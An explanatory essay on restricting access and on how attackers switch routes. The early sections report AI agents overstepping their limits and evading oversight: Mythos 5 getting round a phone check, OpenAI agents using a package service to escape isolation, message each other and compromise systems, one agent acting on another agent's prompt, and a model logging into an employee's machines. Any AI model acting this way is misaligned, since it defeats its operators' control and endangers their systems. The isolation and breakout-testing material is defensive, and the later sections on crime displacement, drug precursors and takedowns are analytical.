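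Mythos 5 also ran into restrictions that other companies had imposed. To publish the package, it needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It failed to find a free number or get money to buy one. The phone check and the lack of money delayed the model only until it found a free email provider that the package site hadn't blocked.

OpenAI's July incident began with an exception to a limit. For some tests and training tasks, OpenAI had switched off internet access and communication between agents, but it still let models install software through an internal package service that was connected to the internet. From May onwards, agents found ways to use this service to reach the internet and leave one another messages. In July they compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One OpenAI team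 had seen signs of the agents' activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't understand what had caused it. They rebuilt the service, the tests resumed, and the agents regained access.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) distinguishes between Anthropic's models, which had internet access by accident, and OpenAI's, which escaped. Testing the connection would have revealed Anthropic's error. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the package service contained flaws that nobody knew about. Applying least privilege more strictly might have helped, because the models needed software packages but not a live service with its own route to the internet.

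The OpenAI incident also shows that the causes of harm can combine. One agent questioned whether an action was within its task, then took the action after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. The operator had not authorised the message or the action.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access to make a test more realistic, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions on the live internet. No restriction had failed, because the testers had granted the access deliberately.

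Good instructions reduce the risk. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. But laboratories run such tests many thousands of times. If one run in 100 had caused trouble before, a hundredfold improvement would still leave ten harmful runs in every 100,000. Limits on access also reduce what each remaining attempt can achieve.

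### Training without the live internet

Both companies have since made isolation the default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to follow these rules:

- The test environment has no internet access unless the test requires it. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the access keys for the model stay outside the environment.
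- The tester checks the isolation before every evaluation, and lets the model try to break out under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- The prompt says which systems are off limits, and phrases this as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access").

The last rule follows from the incidents. If the claim is false, a model that finds an open connection has some reason to conclude that the internet it has reached is fake. An instruction remains clear even if someone has left the connection open.

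Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to customer data or model weights.

OpenAI now trains its most advanced models offline. Tasks that involve the web use a stored copy of it, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. OpenAI set out its overall approach in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, describes three barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the host computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. If a model gets online anyway, monitoring software stops the job automatically. Researchers can also order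 a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds.

OpenAI had already learned that one barrier was not enough. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured DNS server, the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

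The company has since tested the new barriers by telling its strongest models to break out, which they spent hundreds of billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) trying to do. Kitson reports that some escaped their sandboxes and others found ways to communicate between machines that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and sent corrections to the open-source projects whose software it uses. The test is stronger evidence than a checklist because it tries the barriers against the kind of agent they have to contain. But it can't show that a better model would fail to escape, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find weaknesses that today's have missed.

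The isolation is also incomplete, because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Each connection has to be narrow enough not to become another package service.

### Why permissions widen

An agent with fewer tools does less useful work. In the customer-email example, suppose 30 of the day's 200 emails need an answer from an engineer or the accounts department. An agent with an employee's account can find the right person and ask. The agent that can only reply has to leave those emails to support staff, who spend four minutes on each, or two hours a day in total. At $30 an hour and 250 working days a year, the restriction costs the firm $15,000 a year.

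The wide permissions put $20,000 at risk each time something goes wrong. On these figures, they would save the firm money unless it expected more than three incidents every four years. This calculation leaves out stolen customer data and emails to outsiders, which could easily reverse the result. But a manager sees two hours of work every day and may never see an incident, so the manager will probably choose the wide permissions.

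Partial access is usually an option. The firm could let the agent forward an email to one internal queue, where staff pass it to the right person. That would save most of the two hours without giving the agent the directory. It would also give phishers a small new route, because their text could reach staff through a colleague they trust, so the queue should mark such messages as coming from outside.

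OpenAI keeps a model in an isolated environment during research. Before release, it lets staff use the model for real work, which gives the model access to the internet and to the company's internal chat, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and requires a safety review first. It accepts the risk because a model without this access is of little use to a programmer, and because it wants to see how the model behaves in real work before the public gets it.

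An agent that works for a particular person often inherits that person's access. OpenAI describes an internal model that noticed a computing resource had disappeared and, for no good reason, logged in to other machines belonging to the same employee. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines but failed. OpenAI rated the episode as low severity. It still illustrates the case for least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, because the agent got into machines it didn't need and was stopped only by the limits of the employee's own access.

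OpenAI says the stricter isolation has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring an agent closely instead of restricting it requires extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

Restricting an agent's access too much can also create danger. Anthropic warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when they can't do it as intended. In OpenAI's July incident, 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Those tasks were hard for reasons other than missing permissions, but an agent that lacks a tool it needs may react in the same way. Least privilege should therefore still leave an agent enough access to do its tasks. An operator who removes a tool should also remove the tasks that depend on it, or give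 the agent an easy way to hand them to a person.

Permissions also accumulate because removing them takes effort that nobody rewards. An operator can counter this by making every permission expire unless someone renews it, and by checking the logs for permissions the agent never uses. If the email agent hasn't opened the staff directory in three months, the firm can remove that access without losing anything.

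## What attackers do when a resource is restricted

An attacker who loses access to a resource may look for another way to reach the same goal. How much a restriction helps depends on how many attackers give up and how much damage the rest do after switching to another method.

### Ways to switch

Suppose a company closes its staff directory to a phisher. The harm can continue in at least five ways:

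| Switch to another | What happens |
|---|---|
| Source | The phisher buys the same addresses in a leaked list |
| Method | The phisher rings the switchboard instead of sending emails |
| Target | The phisher emails the staff of another company |
| Time | The phisher waits until a conference publishes its speakers' addresses |
| Offender | The phisher gives up, and a criminal with better lists moves in |

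Guerette's guide for American police, *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (2009), also counts it as displacement when an offender switches to a different crime, such as selling goods that don't exist. If a new offender takes over, Guerette calls it "replacement" rather than displacement, because the original offender hasn't switched to anything. The victims lose just as much either way, so a defender should count replacement too.

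### How switching can still leave less harm

Substitution is full if every attack that a restriction stops comes back in another form, and partial if only some do. Guerette gives the example of a police project that prevents 100 crimes in one area while 50 more occur nearby, for a net reduction of 50. If each of the original crimes did $1,000 of damage, the possible outcomes include these:

| What the offenders do | Crimes that come back | Damage from each | Harm prevented |
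|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | – | $100,000 |
| Half switch to something equally harmful | 50 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| All switch to something equally harmful | 100 | $1,000 | $0 |
| All switch to something a quarter as harmful | 100 | $250 | $75,000 |
| Half switch to something three times as harmful | 50 | $3,000 | –$50,000 |

In general:

> harm prevented = crimes stopped × (damage from each – share that come back × damage from each that comes back)

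Full substitution can therefore be better than partial substitution if the new crimes are mild enough. This matters most for the worst weapons. Someone who can't get the DNA for a pathogen and turns to a gun is still very dangerous, but can't start a pandemic. The most worrying case is the last row, which could arise if phishers who can no longer reach large companies turned to small ones that would never recover from the loss.

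### When a restriction protects people it didn't cover

Sometimes crime also falls in places or at times that a measure didn't cover. Criminologists call this "diffusion of benefits", and Guerette explains it in two ways. Offenders may hear about a measure without knowing how far it extends, and so fear getting caught in places where nothing has changed. They may also overestimate how much harder the crime has become and decide it is no longer worth the effort.

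Something similar could happen with contact details. If several engineering firms stop publishing their accounts clerks' details, a criminal who wastes a week on those firms may give up on the whole industry, including firms that still publish theirs.

### How often crime moves elsewhere

The evidence on substitution comes mostly from offline crime. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 that allowed some check on whether crime had moved. Many of these looked for several kinds of displacement, so there were 574 checks in all. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them and a spread of benefits in 27 percent. Guerette's guide breaks down 572 of the checks:

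| What might have changed | Checks | Displacement seen | Spread of benefits seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The four rows that aren't about place are a better guide to online attacks than the totals, since a phisher can email any company from anywhere. In those rows combined, displacement appeared in 28 percent of checks and a spread of benefits in only 17 percent. The two look equally common in the totals because nearly half of the checks were about place.

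The numbers are also rough. Two reviewers judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or a spread of benefits, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the evaluations were too weakly designed to establish either with certainty. Most of them didn't compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented. In 13 studies that allowed this comparison for crime moving to other places, usually less crime moved than was prevented. Guerette adds that some displacement is invisible, because offenders may move to another police force's area or switch to crimes that people rarely report.

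Even so, the review is hard to reconcile with the belief that criminals always find another way. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing focused on particular places in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*. The benefits seemed more likely to spread than the crime was to move elsewhere. In one case from Guerette's guide that closely resembles an access restriction, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no sign that the fraudsters had turned to other crimes.

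### The ingredients of methamphetamine

Drug makers have much stronger reasons to switch than a casual thief, because their customers keep paying. In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of the chemicals that people use to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what happened next:

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Complete within 4 months |
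| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Nearly complete within 18 months |
| Serious methamphetamine arrests | Fell by 50% | Nearly complete within 18 months |

The researchers found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. But if hospital admissions halved at once and then climbed back steadily over 18 months, hospitals avoided about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions, a large benefit even though the effect was temporary. Tracking only the price would have missed most of that benefit, which is a reason not to judge restrictions on fake accounts by the price of verification codes alone.

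Governments tightened the controls several more times, and producers kept adapting. American states restricted sales of cold medicines that contain the ingredients. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that these restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36 percent. Mexico introduced restrictions too. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Availability in the United States*, American methamphetamine prices peaked in 2007, then fell significantly in 2008 and 2009 as producers got around the Mexican rules.

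Brookings (2024) reports that production eventually shifted to large operations in Mexico. The drug became stronger, cheaper at a given purity and easier to get, and more people died. Brookings thinks the controls may have encouraged producers to innovate, although they might have done so anyway.

The Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated the methamphetamine market, also regulated the drug's ingredients. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved afterwards, and that there was no clear fall in poisonings. This looks like a change of offender, in which the amateurs lost their supplies and better-connected criminals replaced them.

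### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called "booters" sell these attacks from a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to disconnect an opponent from an online game. Booters supply attacks to people who lack the skill to launch their own, so closing one is an access restriction.

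Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied what was then the largest police campaign against booters. The researchers hosted the warning pages that police put in place of the seized sites, so they could count how many people still tried to visit. They also used four datasets covering tens of millions of attacks, and adjusted for seasons and longer trends.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
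|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48, about half of those operating | 11, of which 9 had been seized before |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Down 20–40% for at most about six weeks | Almost none |

Even if attacks fell by 40 percent for the full six weeks, the campaign prevented less than 5 percent of a year's attacks. The true figure may be lower, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. Two of the four sets of records showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no takedown.

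The booters that returned got 80 to 90 percent less traffic than before, but attacks still recovered, so most customers must have gone elsewhere or found other methods. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many users already knew of alternatives. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* attributes the recovery to many smaller services and reports that the two largest booters survived both waves.

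A restriction can also make the next one harder to enforce, because attackers learn from it. The operators needed a median of eight hours to get a site running after registering its new address in the first wave, but only two hours in the second. They also moved away from companies that American police could easily reach. The share of seized addresses registered in the US fell from 88 percent in the first wave to 69 percent in the second. SecurityWeek describes a similar move by the criminals behind Lumma, a program that steals passwords. After a takedown, they relied less on the American company Cloudflare and more on other providers, including Russian ones that may be less willing to help the police.

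Phishing services are similarly resilient. In March 2026, European police and several companies took down 330 web addresses belonging to Tycoon2FA, which lets people with little technical skill run sophisticated phishing campaigns. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that it kept operating. Users can also switch to a competitor. SpyCloud, a security company, saw a sharp rise in Lumma malware infections after police took down two rival programs, and suspects that some of their users switched to Lumma because it was the next most capable option.

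The booter campaign had some lasting effects. Of the 48 operators in the first wave, 23 never returned, and at least one tried to sell his source code. The British police also ran fake booters that warned people who signed up, and forum users became more afraid of arrest than five years earlier. Vu and colleagues argue that leaving only skilled individuals able to launch such attacks would itself be a success.

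After restrictions, the methamphetamine supply took up to 18 months to recover, while denial-of-service attacks took six weeks. This is probably because a booter, a service that sells such attacks, needs a new web address, which costs a few dollars, while a drug maker needs a new source of chemicals.

### Whether AI makes switching cheaper

Guerette lists several reasons why offenders often don't switch. They may not know how to commit other crimes, they avoid unfamiliar places and methods, and they need time to look for new opportunities. AI weakens all of these reasons. A model can explain an unfamiliar method, and an agent can look for suppliers, study a new industry or rewrite a program for a different platform while its user does other things. The criminals in Guerette and Bowers' review had to do that work themselves, so the review's 26 percent figure may well be too low for criminals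 who use AI.

New methods also spread faster than new materials. Goemans and colleagues point out that once someone has worked out how to build a useful set of tools around a model, the method spreads freely. Special assets such as classified data or military hardware help only the few who hold them.

AI models are often easy to replace. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the computing power needed to repeat well-known campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images using small open models. Ordinary consumer hardware was enough for nearly all of them. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would meet even the highest estimates. Puri grants that small models may not yet be good enough for every campaign, but the model size needed for a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Limits on computing power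 tight enough to stop these campaigns would also block common business and research uses, which need more of it. Because a fraudster who loses access to one model can switch to another, a defender may do better to restrict something else the fraud needs.

The main counter-argument is that attackers can get around a restriction only if another route exists. AI can't create a tonne of a controlled chemical or give a new email account a ten-year history with a company. Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, got around a phone check only because it found another email provider.

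Trusted identities are a less secure barrier than materials, because AI can imitate many of the signs people use to recognise each other. A cloned voice may convince a clerk that the finance director is calling, but it doesn't help the criminal if the clerk hangs up and rings the director's usual number. Identity checks therefore resist AI best when they depend on control of something, such as a phone line, rather than on how a person looks, sounds or writes.

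AI also weakens the unintended protection that a restriction gives people it doesn't cover. A criminal who gives up on an entire industry after a bad week is making a mistake, and software that tracks the returns from each company would quickly correct it.

### When one company's gain is another's loss

A company that hides its staff directory may just divert phishers to other companies. Suppose a gang sends 1,000 phishing emails a week to each of ten similar firms, and each email causes $10 of damage on average. One firm then hides its staff details so well that the gang can't reach anyone there, so the gang sends 800 of that firm's 1,000 weekly emails to the other nine firms instead.

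| | Weekly gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Damage the firm avoids | $10,000 |
| Extra damage to the other nine | –$8,000 |
| Cost of hiding the details | –$3,000 |
| Result for the firm | $7,000 |
| Result for all ten firms | –$1,000 |

The firm has good reason to hide its details, even though doing so leaves the ten firms worse off as a group. If all ten hide theirs, they spend $30,000 a week and avoid $100,000 of damage. Whether the public gains then depends on where the gang goes next. If it sends 80 percent of the emails to another, equally vulnerable industry, the public has a net loss of $10,000 a week.

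This example assumes that the gang can send only so many emails. That is realistic for criminals who research each victim by hand, because they can spend the time they save on one firm attacking another. But if each email takes almost no effort, the gang is probably already writing to everyone worth attacking. Hiding one firm's staff then doesn't free up capacity for more attacks on other firms, so those firms are no worse off. As AI reduces the effort each attack takes, companies may therefore have less reason to worry about diverting phishers to other firms.

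Police forces face a similar conflict of interest. Slides from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing quote an officer on displaced crime: "as long as it is outside of our jurisdiction, we don't care." Guerette notes that most police projects don't check whether crime has moved.

A defender can also receive only part of the benefit of a defense. A company could add fake employees to its directory and forward any phishing emails they receive to its email provider, which could then block the sender for all its customers. Those customers would share the benefit, but the company would bear the whole cost, so too few companies would do it. Hidden car transmitters have the same problem because they also protect cars without them.

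### Attackers who want one particular victim

An attacker who wants a particular arms manufacturer's files can't get them from an unrelated company, so making that manufacturer harder to attack shifts little harm to such companies. The manufacturer's own benefit is therefore close to the benefit to society. But the attacker will work harder to find another source or method, or will wait. Guerette expects committed offenders to keep looking for opportunities, while opportunists are more likely to stop.

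Such an attacker can still change whom they deceive, even with the same final victim. If the engineers are out of reach, the attacker can try a receptionist, a supplier or a former employee. The manufacturer therefore has to consider everyone who could provide a way in, whereas a firm that worries only about opportunists may be safe once it is less profitable to attack than other firms.

Tests of a restriction should distinguish between opportunists and determined attackers. To test a company's protection against opportunists, testers could give an attacker a fixed budget and a list of 50 companies that includes it, and see how often the attacker chooses it. To test its protection against a determined attacker, they should name the company as the target and measure how much time and money the attacker needs to get in.

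### When a delay is worth having

A restriction that attackers can get around in six weeks may still be worthwhile, because some attacks are pointless if they come late. Vu and colleagues mention teenagers who use booters to disrupt online exams at school, and a booter that returns after the exam is no use to them. A propaganda campaign meant to influence an election also fails if it isn't ready until after the vote.

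Other attacks can wait, and delaying them helps only if the defender uses the time. Suppose phishing costs a company $10,000 a week, and the company hides its directory. The phishers take eight weeks to get the addresses elsewhere, then send all the emails they had planned for those weeks. If nothing else has changed, the company has postponed $80,000 of losses and prevented none. But if it spends the eight weeks introducing a rule that staff must confirm payment requests by phone, and this stops 80 percent of the fraud, the postponed emails cost only $16,000, so the delay has saved $64,000. It would save less if the rule took longer than eight weeks to introduce.

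DNA screening can delay attackers in the same way, but a government that treated the delay as a solution and postponed work on vaccines would lose most of the benefit.

Repeating a temporary measure can work, but each round may achieve less. By the second wave of takedowns, the least committed booter operators had already left, and some of those who remained kept spare web addresses ready. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024. Law enforcement favours the run-up to Christmas because more people play games over the holidays, and more attacks usually follow. The 2021 data cast some doubt on this timing, since attacks fell that Christmas without police intervention. School exams might be a better time, because a few weeks' disruption could last through the whole exam period.
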